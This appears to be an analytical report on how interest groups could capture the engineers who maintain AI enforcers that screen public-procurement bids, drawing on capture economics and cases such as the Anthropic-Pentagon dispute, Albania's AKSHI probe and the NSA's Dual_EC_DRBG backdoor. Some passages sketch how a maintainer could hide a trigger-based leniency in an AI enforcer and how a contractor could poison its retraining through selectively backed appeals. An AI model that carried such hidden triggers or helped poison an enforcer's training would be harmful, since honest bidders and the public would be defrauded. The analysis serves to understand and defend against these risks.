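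The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly gone, as had the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors now need only make "reasonable efforts" to ensure a model answers factually. But the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. Each side got part of what it wanted, much as Peltzman would have predicted.

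Whether any of this resembles capture depends on whose model it is. The US government was acting as principal when it set terms for the tools it buys, and it published those terms, so anyone could criticise them. Critics may think the terms are bad, but setting them was closer to a lawful amendment than to capture. However, if a vendor retrains a model to satisfy Washington and then rents the same model to a procurement authority in another country, the US government is, for that authority, an outside interest that has already influenced the maintainers.

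### The company that supplies the model

A vendor wants to keep its contract and be hard to replace. It may also want its views about acceptable use to prevail after the sale. It employs many of the maintainers, so it hardly needs to approach them, and it can act through retraining, filters and updates. If it also sells to the contractors whom the enforcer polices, it has a reason to please them.

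The US military raised this worry about Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded in February 2026 that the company accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and in March Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk. His department ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

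Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that the designation was arbitrary, exceeded the department's authority and violated the Constitution. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected the company's challenge by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk of the kind the law covers. In November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained that the judges had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

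The D.C. Circuit treated the designation before it as a reasonable response to a vendor's power over its product. In August, a federal court in California had reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) gives the technology industry's objection that the D.C. ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors unsure where they stand. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

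The government's argument about influence would apply to any vendor whose staff can alter a model after delivery, whatever the vendor's views. It is a useful description of the access maintainers have, but poor evidence that vendors abuse it, because the majority had to decide whether the department could reasonably see a risk, not whether Anthropic had ever tampered with a model. The disputed limits were also written into a contract, so the customer could read and refuse them, as Hegseth did. Capture of an enforcer's maintainers would more likely involve a change that the principal never saw. The GSA has since addressed part of the problem in its contract terms. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the final clause overrides any conflicting vendor policy.

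### Campaigners and foreign states

Ideological campaigners fit Stigler's theory badly, because they may gain no money. They might want a benefits system to check immigrants more closely, or a policing system to stop flagging certain neighbourhoods. They would naturally target the guides that tell annotators how to label cases and the tests that define bias, since whoever writes a bias test decides which answers count as neutral. Olson's arithmetic also applies less well to them, because people who care enough about a cause will give up a Saturday for it without expecting €21 back.

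Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in 2025 because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Under their settlement that August, Meta took him on as an adviser on ideological and political bias in its AI. The case shows that one determined person with a good legal claim can get a say in how a company adjusts its model, which ordinary users don't have. A campaigner with the opposite politics could use the same method. Meta's chatbot is not an AI enforcer, and the company agreed to the arrangement openly, so this was not capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition. The settlement also doesn't show that his advice changed any of the chatbot's answers.

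A foreign state might want an enforcer to favour its exporters, overlook its front companies or work badly. It would probably aim at the parts of the system that come from abroad, such as a base model or a component that domestic engineers reuse without inspecting. In its memo, the American budget office suggests asking vendors what training took place outside the United States and what they changed to satisfy other governments' regulations. Crowell reported that in June 2026 the GSA asked whether its draft dealt adequately with foreign owners who might covertly alter a model's outputs or decisions while the contractor stayed the same. An earlier draft had prohibited foreign AI components, but in the June version the GSA asked contractors only to "maximize" their use of American models.

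### The maintainers' own interests

The engineers, like the twelve contractors, are a small group with a large stake, and they already share an office. They might like a bigger budget, fewer emergency calls at night and a system that nobody else can service. Even without bad intent, the team will be tempted to raise the penalty for false alarms if each one brings an angry phone call and nobody complains about missed violations. It could also leave the documentation thin, choose tests that the next version will pass and delay awkward repairs.

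Stigler treated occupations as interest groups. He studied when American states began to license trades such as barbering and embalming, expecting larger and more urban trades to have been licensed sooner. The results leaned that way but were weak, with more than half of his coefficients not significant. Engineers were among the occupations with no licensing or only partial licensing, which he attributed to their national market. Employers can recruit elsewhere if one state's engineers become expensive. They would have less of this protection with a system that only its current staff understand.

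Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture could cover maintainers who bend enforcement for their own benefit, but not ordinary corner-cutting. Corner-cutting might still matter to an outside interest, because it would be easier to ask for a change that the maintainers already wanted.

### How well the theory fits engineers

Stigler described a market in which industries buy favourable regulation and political parties sell it for what he called "votes and resources", such as campaign contributions and jobs for party workers. When the regulator is an AI enforcer, the buyers look much the same, but the sellers are different. An engineer at the procurement authority never stands for election, so she has no use for the contractors' votes or campaign contributions.

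Carrigan and Coglianese similarly object that Stigler made little effort in the original theory to distinguish legislators from the staff of regulatory agencies, who work under different incentives and are affected by what legislators do. Maintainers are even further removed from legislators, especially if they work for a vendor. An interest could still follow Stigler's route by winning over the politicians who control the principal, and the principal would then instruct the engineers. In that case the politicians are captured, and the engineers may be carrying out a lawful order.

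To win over the engineers directly, an interest must offer something they value. Pay and future jobs are the obvious examples, but help with a hard technical problem or the good opinion of respected colleagues might also work. Stigler's closing advice on railway regulation largely applies here. He thought it useless to preach to railway commissioners, and said that getting a different commission required changing its political support and rewarding commissioners for something other than their services to the railways. An institution could similarly change what its engineers are rewarded for, if it knew what they were being rewarded for now.

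The theory also overstates the strength of the interests. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that Congress and the agencies deregulated American airlines and trucking within about a decade of Stigler's article, removing the barriers to entry that he said industries value. They add that other scholars doubt that officials act only from self-interest, since some take public jobs because they believe in the work. There is no reason to think engineers are different.

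Direct evidence about maintainers is scarce. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture American regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials take up, and thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. The interviews record what these experts feared two years ago but don't measure how often it happened. In May 2026, Abeba Birhane and colleagues reviewed 100 articles more systematically and identified 249 instances of capture. Their total depends on what the articles' writers chose to cover and excludes influence that nobody noticed.

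Both studies examine AI companies' influence on the people who regulate AI. Maintainers are in a different position, because pressure on them may come from a builder or a ministry with no AI business, and an AI company may employ them.

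## Payment, future jobs and threats

The most direct ways to influence an engineer are to pay her, offer her a job or threaten her. These are forms of material capture, which also includes favours. Economists have worked out how much a government supervisor must earn from an honest report before a firm stops trying to bribe her. Their result fits an engineer who finds a fault in an AI enforcer and could keep quiet about it, but it fits less well if she creates the fault herself.

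### The price of a supervisor's silence

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; final version 1991) describes a three-level hierarchy in which Congress is the principal and an agency supervises a monopoly firm on its behalf. The firm is either efficient or inefficient, and at first only the firm knows which. Congress covers the firm's costs and pays it a fee on top. An efficient firm would like to pass for an inefficient one, because it could then meet an easy cost target with little effort and still keep the fee.

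Congress lacks the time and expertise to check whether the firm is efficient. The agency investigates, and either learns the truth or learns nothing. If it finds that the firm is efficient, it can prove this to Congress or pretend that it found nothing, but it cannot forge evidence. An efficient firm therefore has a reason to pay the agency to stay silent.

Let *G* be the firm's gain from silence. A secret payment wastes money, because the firm must spend 1 + λ euros to give the agency a benefit worth one euro. The extra amount, λ, reflects the risk of prosecution, the fact that officials would rather have the cash than the expensive dinner it paid for, and their discomfort at betraying the public. If Congress pays a reward *R* for a damaging report, the firm has to make up for the lost reward to buy silence, which costs it (1 + λ) × *R*. It has nothing to gain from a bribe if this cost is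 at least as large as *G*, or equivalently if:

*R* ≥ *G* / (1 + λ)

If the firm stands to gain €10 million, it would spend up to that much, but with a λ of 0.5 only two thirds of the money would benefit the official, so the reward must be at least about €6.7 million. If stricter policing raised λ to 1, a reward of €5 million would be enough. If the firm found a nearly costless way to pay, with a λ of 0.1, Congress would have to offer €9.1 million.

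Congress pays the reward only when the agency produces the evidence, but it has to raise the money through taxes, which do some economic damage. So it also tries to reduce *G* by giving a firm that appears inefficient a contract closer to "cost-plus", which reimburses most of what the firm spends. An efficient firm then has less to gain by pretending to be inefficient. But a firm on such a contract has little reason to cut its costs, and its customers pay higher prices.

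Nobody in this basic model pays a bribe, because Congress has made sure that none is worthwhile. The public still bears the cost of the rewards and the weak contracts. Laffont and Tirole therefore think that attempts at capture are probably only the "tip of the iceberg", and that the larger part consists of rules meant to prevent them.

The model also changes the account of which groups have influence. Stigler and Olson looked mainly at how much a group stands to gain and how easily it can organise. In Laffont and Tirole's account, it also matters whether the group benefits from the truth or from ignorance, because the agency can only hide information. Consumers who want the truth to come out gain nothing by paying it, however well they organise. Groups that prefer ignorance can help one another by accident. If neighbours of a polluting plant want it to produce less, and a poorly informed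 Congress settles for lower output, then the neighbours and the plant's owner both benefit when the agency stays quiet.

### An engineer in the supervisor's place

Suppose an engineer at the procurement authority finds during testing that its AI enforcer misses bid-rigging when sister companies bid from different addresses. One contractor gains €10 million a year from this trick. The engineer can show the authority her results or say she found nothing. If λ is again 0.5, the authority must ensure that an honest report is worth about €6.7 million to her.

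No public body pays that much for a bug report. But that figure is for an engineer who finds bribery only mildly distasteful. If she found it so distasteful or frightening that a €10 bribe was worth only €1 to her, λ would be 9 and a reward of €1 million would be enough. She is unlikely to get even that much, so in practice the authority relies on her to refuse bribes that would leave her better off.

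The gain from her silence could also be much larger than €10 million, because a fault in the software affects every later tender. If nobody else is likely to find it for five years, the contractor gains €50 million and the necessary reward rises to €33 million. The vendor that supplies the system may also want her to stay silent, since it could lose the contract if the fault became known. If the vendor employs her, it can reward her silence with an ordinary promotion, which wastes little and looks innocent.

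The contractor would also have trouble finding the engineer. In the model, the firm knows what the supervisor has learned, but a contractor would not normally know what an engineer saw in a test, or which of the twelve saw it. It would have to sound out several people, any of whom might report the contractor, or wait for her to come forward and incriminate herself. Finding her becomes harder if the authority splits the relevant work among several engineers.

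A more troublesome assumption in the model is that the supervisor cannot forge evidence. An engineer can create a fault and then claim the reward for finding it, so a generous reward might leave the authority with more faults than before.

The model also assumes that an honest supervisor has evidence for what she reports. Suppose the contractor asks the engineer to add its name to the exemption list, and she refuses. The system then works as it should, so she can report only a conversation that the contractor will deny. Laffont and Tirole treat unprovable claims separately, in a variant where a firm tells Congress which of its customers are cheaper to serve. They find that Congress may then do better by tolerating some side payments than by preventing them all.

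The authority relies mostly on what the engineer stands to lose to prevent tampering. Suppose she has a 20% chance of being caught, which would cost her €1 million in future earnings. A bribe worth a little over €200,000 to her would be tempting, and it would cost the contractor about €300,000. If the chance of being caught were 90%, the contractor would need about €1.35 million, still a good investment if the tampering earns it €10 million a year. The numbers are invented, but even very good detection might not be enough by itself when the stakes are this large. Laffont and Tirole's general remedy of reducing the stakes would apply to the engineers too, for example by limiting how much money depends on any one setting.

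### Patent examiners and securities lawyers

Laffont and Tirole thought cash bribes were possible but not common. Officials are more likely to hope for a later job with the firm or its lawyers. They may also become friends with its managers, or enjoy a quiet life because the firm does not criticise them in public. Laffont and Tirole quote J. Ronald Fox, a former US assistant secretary of defence, who warned that an officer who controls a contractor too firmly may damage his chances of a second career.

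People call this movement of staff between an overseeing body and those it oversees the revolving door. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, note that many see promised jobs and bribes as substitute ways for a firm to capture its regulator. Jobs may be safer, since an official can go easy on a firm simply because she hopes it will hire her. Her later hiring may be public, but an investigator would find no deal behind it.

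Patent examiners are a useful comparison for maintainers because they are technical staff whose judgments are hard for outsiders to question. Examiners decide whether inventions deserve patents, and the companies that apply for patents also hire examiners. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) uses US Patent and Trademark Office records to compare examiners' decisions on applications from their later employers with their decisions on other applications. It reports that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them.

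That result alone could have an innocent explanation, but three further findings by Tabakovic and Wollmann make it less likely. An examiner might specialise in a field where one company does excellent work, grant it many patents because its inventions deserve them, and then join the company because she knows the field. However, examiners were also lenient towards prospective employers, not just the firms that actually hired them. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners and weaker in recessions, and there is no obvious reason for the quality of a company's inventions to follow the job market. The patents in question also made broader claims but received fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that they were worse than average.

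This is some of the best evidence that the prospect of a job can bias a technical decision. It doesn't quite meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, because it shows more about what examiners did than about what firms intended. A company might hire former examiners simply because they understand patents, and examiners might be generous in the hope of a job that nobody had offered or suggested.

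Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, seem to respond to the same temptation in the opposite way. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) tested two hypotheses about how the prospect of future jobs might affect these lawyers. Under "rent seeking", a lawyer goes easy on defendants to win favour with the private law firms that represent them. Under "human capital", she pursues cases more aggressively, because a tough record shows those firms how good she is.

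An early version of the study covered 336 SEC lawyers and civil cases from 1990 to 2007, according to Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012). Lawyers who later joined firms that defended clients against the SEC tended to be more aggressive than their colleagues, and were more inclined to name chief executives as defendants or refer cases to the Justice Department for possible criminal charges. This supports the human capital hypothesis.

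Michael Smallberg, who had investigated the SEC's revolving door, objected in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts S.E.C* that the researchers had looked only at lawyers involved in litigation. He said he had found contacts between current and former staff long before any case reached litigation. If a friendly phone call persuades the SEC to drop an inquiry, the case never enters a database of lawsuits. Smallberg did not dispute the findings, and the researchers described their evidence as "initial".

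CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) makes the wider point that scholars' verdicts on the revolving door vary with the agency or department they study. One likely reason examiners and SEC lawyers differ is what a future employer can see. A law firm that watches an SEC lawyer argue against it in court may want her on its side. An examiner also shows some skill when she rejects a weak application, but the main effect is to annoy the applicant.

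The prospect of a future job could lead maintainers to strengthen an enforcer or to leave it weak. An engineer whose next job is likely to be at an AI company has a reason to build an enforcer that catches everything, since the company would be paying for her skill with models. An engineer who knows only the procurement authority's system may appeal most to contractors and the consultants who prepare their bids. They would value her knowledge of the system's weaknesses, which is worth more if nobody has fixed them.

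Maintainers are probably more like patent examiners than SEC lawyers in who notices their work. If an engineer improves a test set so that a new version catches more bid-rigging, outsiders may never hear of it. But a contractor whose bids start to go through will notice at once, and the engineer responsible could tell the company what she did. Nobody has yet studied maintainers the way Tabakovic and Wollmann studied examiners. Such a study would require records of who changed what in a system and where those people later worked.

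### Capture by threat

Interest groups can threaten officials instead of paying them. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models a policymaker who wants to be re-elected and has to choose the right policy as circumstances change. Her wish to keep office is enough to make her choose well in every circumstance if nobody threatens her, but only in some once "nasty" groups can harass her. An honest and able leader may therefore adopt bad policies or delay needed reforms.

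Threats are dangerous partly because they can be cheap. A group has to pay for a bribe to work, but most of the cost of a threat comes only if it fails and the group has to carry it out. Suppose a contractor's lawyer writes to the engineer who found the bid-rigging fault, saying that his client will sue her personally for €2 million if she spreads false claims about its bids. If she believes the letter and keeps quiet, the contractor never has to go to court. It pays only for the hour the lawyer spent writing the letter, which is far less than the €10 million it might have spent on a bribe.

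Dal Bó and Di Tella conclude that the public should make it harder to put pressure on officials and should give officials "rents", meaning benefits beyond what they would need to accept the job. An official with an attractive position will put up with more harassment to keep it. They add that voters may be rational to ignore damaging stories about a politician's private life, presumably because a hostile group can use such stories to threaten the politician.

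An engineer has some protection while she is anonymous, since a contractor can't threaten someone it can't identify. If her name gets out, she has fewer defences than a minister, who has bodyguards, press officers and a party. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006) studied bribes and threats together in *Plata o Plomo?* (Spanish for "silver or lead") and found that threats discourage able people from entering public life. Good engineers can usually find work elsewhere, so an authority that failed to protect its staff might lose the best of them first.

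Threats can also target people other than the maintainers, such as rival bidders. A bidder that loses to a favoured firm has good reason to appeal, and its appeal may be how the authority learns that its enforcer is too lenient. Anyone who frightens rivals out of appealing can therefore keep a fault hidden without approaching the engineers. Albanian prosecutors say that something similar happened at the agency that built Diella, although the tenders in question were unrelated to Diella's decisions.

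### The AKSHI investigation

AKSHI, the agency behind Prime Minister Edi Rama's AI minister Diella, also runs e-Albania, the website where citizens use hundreds of public services. In December 2025, AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, were put under house arrest as part of an operation by the special anti-corruption prosecutors (SPAK) against eight people.

Prosecutors accuse two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, of directing the scheme. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) listed the charges against them as illegal competition through coercion, unlawful deprivation of liberty, violation of equality in tenders, membership of a structured criminal group and money laundering. Three other businessmen received travel bans because prosecutors suspect them of issuing fictitious invoices and joining sham bids. A senior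 Tirana police officer was also among the eight.

The investigation covers 19 AKSHI tenders with a combined ceiling of about 5.9 billion lek, or €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the group chose winners in advance and inflated the value of the contracts, with help from senior officials. They say it used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw their complaints. According to IntelliNews, prosecutors also suspect the group of kidnapping a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatening to kill him unless he dropped his appeals against more than a dozen tenders. Some of the contracts went through procedures that the state classifies as secret, which would have made it harder for outsiders to notice anything wrong.

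Both alleged leaders evaded arrest at first. French police caught Beqiraj in July 2026 after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power plant, and Albanian police arrested Agasi in Durrës on 26 August. A court approved prosecutors' request to seize assets worth more than €40 million, but an appeals court later overturned part of the order.

Karçanaj's lawyers have had some success. After they appealed, Albania's High Court replaced her house arrest with a ban on leaving the country and a duty to report to the judicial police twice a month, Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK* reported on 6 October 2026. The court's decision eased the restrictions on her but did not end the case. She no longer runs AKSHI, and she remains under investigation over the alleged unequal treatment of bidders. On 12 October she spent more than three hours at the prosecutors'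 office, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*

The investigation was still growing in November. Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Faces Two Additional Charges in AKSHI Investigation* (2026) reported that Vlora Hyseni, a former head of the state intelligence service, faces charges of passive corruption and money laundering. Investigators say they traced two transfers of €250,000 from companies linked to Agasi to a German company linked to one of her brothers. They suspect the money was a bribe for information and support. A third transfer, of about €450,000, fell through because the company meant to receive it was bankrupt. If the suspicion is right, the case is an example of why λ is greater than zero.

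Diella itself had little to do with this. Its development was not among the suspect tenders, its role in judging bids was still a plan in August 2026, and nobody has alleged that anyone altered its decisions. The government has said those decisions will be open to audit, according to IntelliNews.

Carpenter and Moss's three tests (a defensible account of the public interest, a shift away from it, and effective intent by an interest group) give different results for AKSHI's purchasing and for Diella. Few people would dispute that the public wants honest tenders at a fair price. If a court accepts the prosecutors' account, 19 rigged tenders would show a repeated shift away from that interest, and the alleged threats would be good evidence of intent. But AKSHI was buying technology, not regulating, so "corruption" or "bid-rigging" would describe the case better than "regulatory capture". Diella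 fails the second test because it had no record of tender decisions that anyone could have shifted.

The case is still relevant to the maintainers of a future enforcer. If the allegations are true, outsiders influenced tenders worth €59 million through the leaders of the agency that developed Diella. A system that evaluated purchases for the whole Albanian state would affect far more money, so influence over the same officials would be worth more. Rama's appointment of Diella as a minister has not removed this risk. But the accused officials were managers, and prosecutors have not suggested that anyone approached AKSHI's engineers.

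### A rigged lottery

Courts have dealt with at least one insider who tampered with an automated system that made official decisions. Eddie Tipton worked in information security for an association that ran lottery games for American states. He secretly added code to the software that drew the winning numbers so that he could predict them on certain dates. He and people he knew collected prizes in several states, and he pleaded guilty in 2017.

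The case shows that a technical employee can corrupt a system the public trusts to be impartial, and that the change can remain in place for years. The software behaved normally on most days, so an ordinary test was unlikely to reveal the change. A maintainer of an AI enforcer could hide a favour similarly, for example by making the system lenient only towards bids with an unusual combination of features.

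But Tipton's case was fraud rather than capture. He changed how the lottery worked to benefit himself and his associates, not because an outside industry paid or threatened him, and lotteries don't regulate anybody. It would have been closer to capture if he had worked on a system that licensed casinos and a casino company had repeatedly paid him to approve its applications.

Investigators became suspicious of Tipton's scheme because someone tried to collect a large jackpot without revealing who had bought the ticket. A contractor that benefits from a rigged enforcer doesn't have to claim a prize. It wins a contract that some firm was going to win anyway, so the award may not look suspicious.

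## Dependence on information from interested parties

Informational capture is capture through control of the information an official or maintainer depends on. Even an engineer who refuses bribes and ignores threats has to learn how builders prepare their bids, and the builders know the most about this. An interested party can gain this control by sending more material than anyone has time to read, or by being the only one that knows the facts. Maintainers face both problems. Engineers may also retrain an AI enforcer on whatever complaints happen to come in, a problem human inspectors largely avoid.

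### Flooding the agency

In the 1970s, American reformers won laws that gave the public access to government records and a right to be heard in government decisions. Wagner (2010) argued in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* that this openness had a drawback few of them expected. An agency writing a rule must "consider" everything that people submit, but the law does almost nothing to make them keep it short. A well-funded industry can send letters, memoranda, technical comments and petitions for as long as the rule is under discussion, and then threaten to appeal.

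The agency's staff and the other participants all struggle to keep up. A small environmental group that wants to answer the industry has to read the same record, and eventually it runs out of time, money or expertise. Wagner points out that a participant can therefore wear down its opponents instead of having to convince them. When the group drops out, the agency also loses a critic who could have pointed out which submissions to ignore.

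Wagner attributes what she calls information capture to "filter failure", meaning that nobody has to sort their information before handing it over. She developed the argument for pollution and toxics rules at the Environmental Protection Agency, and expects the problem to be worst where the issues are technical and hard to explain to donors or the press. Information capture can defeat officials who are determined to resist industry pressure. It can also arise when nobody is trying to manipulate anything, so some of it falls outside Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires intent.

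A long queue of bug reports could have much the same effect on the procurement authority's engineers, even though no such law obliges them to read every report. Suppose contractors file 900 reports a year about bids that the AI enforcer wrongly flagged, while a residents' group and a few small firms file 30 about bids it wrongly approved. Every report could be accurate, but the team has time to investigate only 310. If it picks at random, it will investigate about 300 of the contractors' reports and 10 of the others. If it starts with the most frequently reported faults, which seems sensible, it may never reach the 30 reports about wrongly approved bids.

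A residents' group can now use AI tools to write a long technical submission with little effort, and engineers can use them to sort the queue. The benefit is limited because the group still lacks the contractors' site records. If everyone sends more, the engineers will see only what the sorting tool selects, and someone has to maintain that tool too.

### Knowledge that only the firm has

An interest that knows something nobody else knows can do well without flooding anyone with information. The political scientist Nolan McCarty modelled this situation in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), using a legislature, an agency and a firm. The legislature decides whether to give the agency power over the firm. The firm decides how much to invest in regulating itself, for example by writing safety procedures and checking that they work. The agency can learn what different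 policies would do only by monitoring those efforts. McCarty calls a policy area complex when this knowledge is concentrated in the firm. His main result is that the more complex the area, the more regulation favours the firm.

A simpler calculation than McCarty's shows why honest staff might go along with this. Suppose the procurement authority's engineers have to decide how far below the expected cost a bid can fall before the AI enforcer flags it as suspiciously cheap. Only the contractors know enough about building costs to work out the best figure for the public, and they will recommend one that is 10 percentage points too generous. The engineers' own guess would typically miss by 12 points in either direction. If the harm grows with the square of the error, the engineers' guess does 144 units of harm on average and the contractors' figure does 100, so the engineers should accept the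 contractors' figure even though they know it is biased. If building costs were simpler and the engineers' guess typically missed by only 5 points, it would do 25 units of harm, and they should ignore the contractors.

If the engineers subtracted 10 from the contractors' figure, contractors who expected this would recommend a higher figure or stop bothering to work one out. McCarty finds a similar problem in his model, where a firm invests less in regulating itself when the agency's aims differ from its own, because it fears the agency will exploit what it learns.

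So an AI enforcer may lean towards contractors only because they knew more, even if they never captured its maintainers. In the example, the contractors' figure left the public better off than the engineers' guess would have. But it would still matter whether the contractors sincerely believed their figure or had padded it, and whether they had kept the cost data from anyone who could have checked.

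McCarty's earlier chapter, *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013), opens with the debate over financial reform after the 2007 crisis. Some reformers wanted to break up the large banks, while their opponents wanted the government to leave the industry's structure alone. The Dodd-Frank Act largely took a middle course, keeping the structure but giving regulators more capacity and powers. McCarty's model suggests a limit to that approach, since extra staff help only if they can get information without depending on the banks.

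Weber (2012), in *Structural Regulation as Antidote to Complexity Capture*, described a widening gap between what financial regulators are able to know and what they need to know. A regulator who fills the gap with the industry's information has in effect made the industry its agent, and runs the usual risk that an agent will serve its own interests. After the financial crisis, for instance, lawmakers wanted plans for winding up large banks that failed, and left the banks to prepare them. Weber calls the result "complexity capture" and thinks it can affect even virtuous regulators. But he also warns that regulators who avoid relying on industry may end up writing increasingly detailed but arbitrary rules.

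### Who supplies the maintainers

The procurement authority's engineers depend on outsiders at almost every stage. The records they use to train the enforcer consist mainly of bids, which contractors wrote, and past decisions, which inspectors based largely on what contractors told them. If a contractor committed a fraud that no inspector caught, its bid is recorded as honest.

The engineers might accept two thousand realistic sample bids from a builders' association to use as test cases. The samples would probably cover every unusual but lawful arrangement that the association's members use, but few of their tricks. Passing this test would show that the system seldom flags honest builders, but little about whether it catches cheating.

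Some labels require an expert. An ordinary annotator can see that a form is missing, but only a structural engineer can judge whether a low-cost foundation is safe. In a small country, most structural engineers work for builders or hope to. They may label the cases honestly and still pass on the industry's idea of an acceptable risk. The authority could hire independent experts, but they may be hard to find.

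Bug reports, like appeals, come mostly from firms that the system has treated harshly. The imbalance in appeals can build up from year to year.

### What an AI enforcer learns from appeals

Suppose that in one year the procurement system issues 1,000 penalties to firms that followed the rules and clears 1,000 firms that broke them. Firms appeal 80% of the wrongful penalties because each one costs them money. Members of the public challenge only 5% of the wrongful clearances because few people ever see the files. If every challenge succeeds and the engineers retrain the system on the corrected cases, 800 of those cases will train it to be more lenient and only 50 will train it to be stricter.

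Errors that nobody challenged stay uncorrected in the records. If the engineers also train the system on those errors, it will learn to clear such bids from 950 wrongful clearances and to be too harsh from only 200 wrongful penalties.

After retraining, the system will probably make fewer wrongful penalties and more wrongful clearances. The next round of appeals will then be less lopsided, but the drift could continue for a long time. There are equal numbers of lessons in each direction only when 80% of the wrongful penalties equals 5% of the wrongful clearances, or sixteen wrongful clearances for every wrongful penalty. If the system still made 2,000 errors a year, about 1,880 of them would then favour the firms.

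The engineers could try to correct the imbalance by giving more weight to the rarer challenged clearances. If they counted each appealed penalty 1.25 times and each challenged clearance 20 times, both weighted totals would be 1,000. But they would need the appeal rates to choose those weights, and nobody has counted the wrongful clearances that went unchallenged. The 50 that someone noticed may also be unusually blatant. The engineers would have to recheck a random sample of approved bids themselves, and no contractor is pressing them to spend time on that.

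This drift can happen without anyone intending it, so it does not meet the intent requirement in Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, even if it does as much damage as a successful lobbying campaign.

A firm could deliberately use appeals to influence how the system is retrained. Suppose a large contractor learns how the engineers retrain the system and wants it to give less weight to missing safety certificates. The contractor pays for lawyers to represent any small firm with a winnable appeal about them. It also accepts some penalties without complaint when an appeal might draw attention to a practice it wants to hide. Each appeal could be lawful and even correct, so an investigator who checked them individually would find nothing wrong. The investigator would have to look at which cases the contractor chose to support and what it said internally about why.

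### A random-number standard shaped by the NSA

The best-documented case of technical staff relying too heavily on an interested party comes from cryptography. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes encryption standards for the US government, and many companies follow them. NIST gets advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which employs many cryptographers. The NSA protects the government's communications, but it also intercepts other people's, so it can benefit if those people use weak encryption.

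Encryption needs random numbers that an opponent can't predict. In June 2006 NIST published a standard, SP 800-90, that included a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. The generator uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. At each step it holds a secret number *s*, and takes its output from the point *sQ* and its next secret number from the point *sP*.

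The danger is that whoever chose the points might have picked a number *d* and set *P* = *dQ*. Such a person could recover *sQ* from the output and multiply it by *d*:

*d* × *sQ* = *s* × *dQ* = *sP*

This reveals the generator's next secret number and therefore all its later output. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities. Anyone who doesn't know *d* can't practically calculate it from *P* and *Q*, so nobody else can exploit the trapdoor or prove that its owner has the key. The NSA supplied the *P* and *Q* used in the standard.

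NIST had plenty of warning. Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, acknowledged in the presentation *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* that people had identified a possible trapdoor and a slight bias in the output while the standard was still in development. The bias arose because the generator threw away too few bits. Outside cryptographers, including Kristian Gjøsteen in Norway and Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko in the Netherlands, published evidence of it in 2006. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed at a conference how the trapdoor would work. NIST changed some of the text but kept the generator, which was still in the January 2012 version of the standard.

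In September 2013, newspapers citing documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden reported that the NSA had used its influence over NIST to insert a backdoor into a random number generator. NIST began a review of its procedures that November and withdrew its support for the generator in April 2014. Its outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, asked seven experts to investigate, including Ron Rivest of MIT and Vint Cerf of Google. According to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014), the board adopted its report unanimously.

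According to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*, the reviewers concluded that NIST had ignored the concerns because it lacked expertise in some areas of cryptography and trusted the NSA too much. The causes Kelsey listed also included NIST's reliance on the NSA for knowledge of elliptic curves, and an insular editing committee that ignored or played down feedback. In *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology advised NIST to hire more cryptographers. The committee accepted that NIST might still ask the NSA for advice, but said NIST "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted".

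The critics had published their results, so NIST's staff did not lack information in McCarty's sense, but too few of them could judge those results confidently and then overrule a more expert partner. The maintainers of an AI enforcer could be in the same position if a vendor assured them that its model was sound and an outside researcher said it wasn't.

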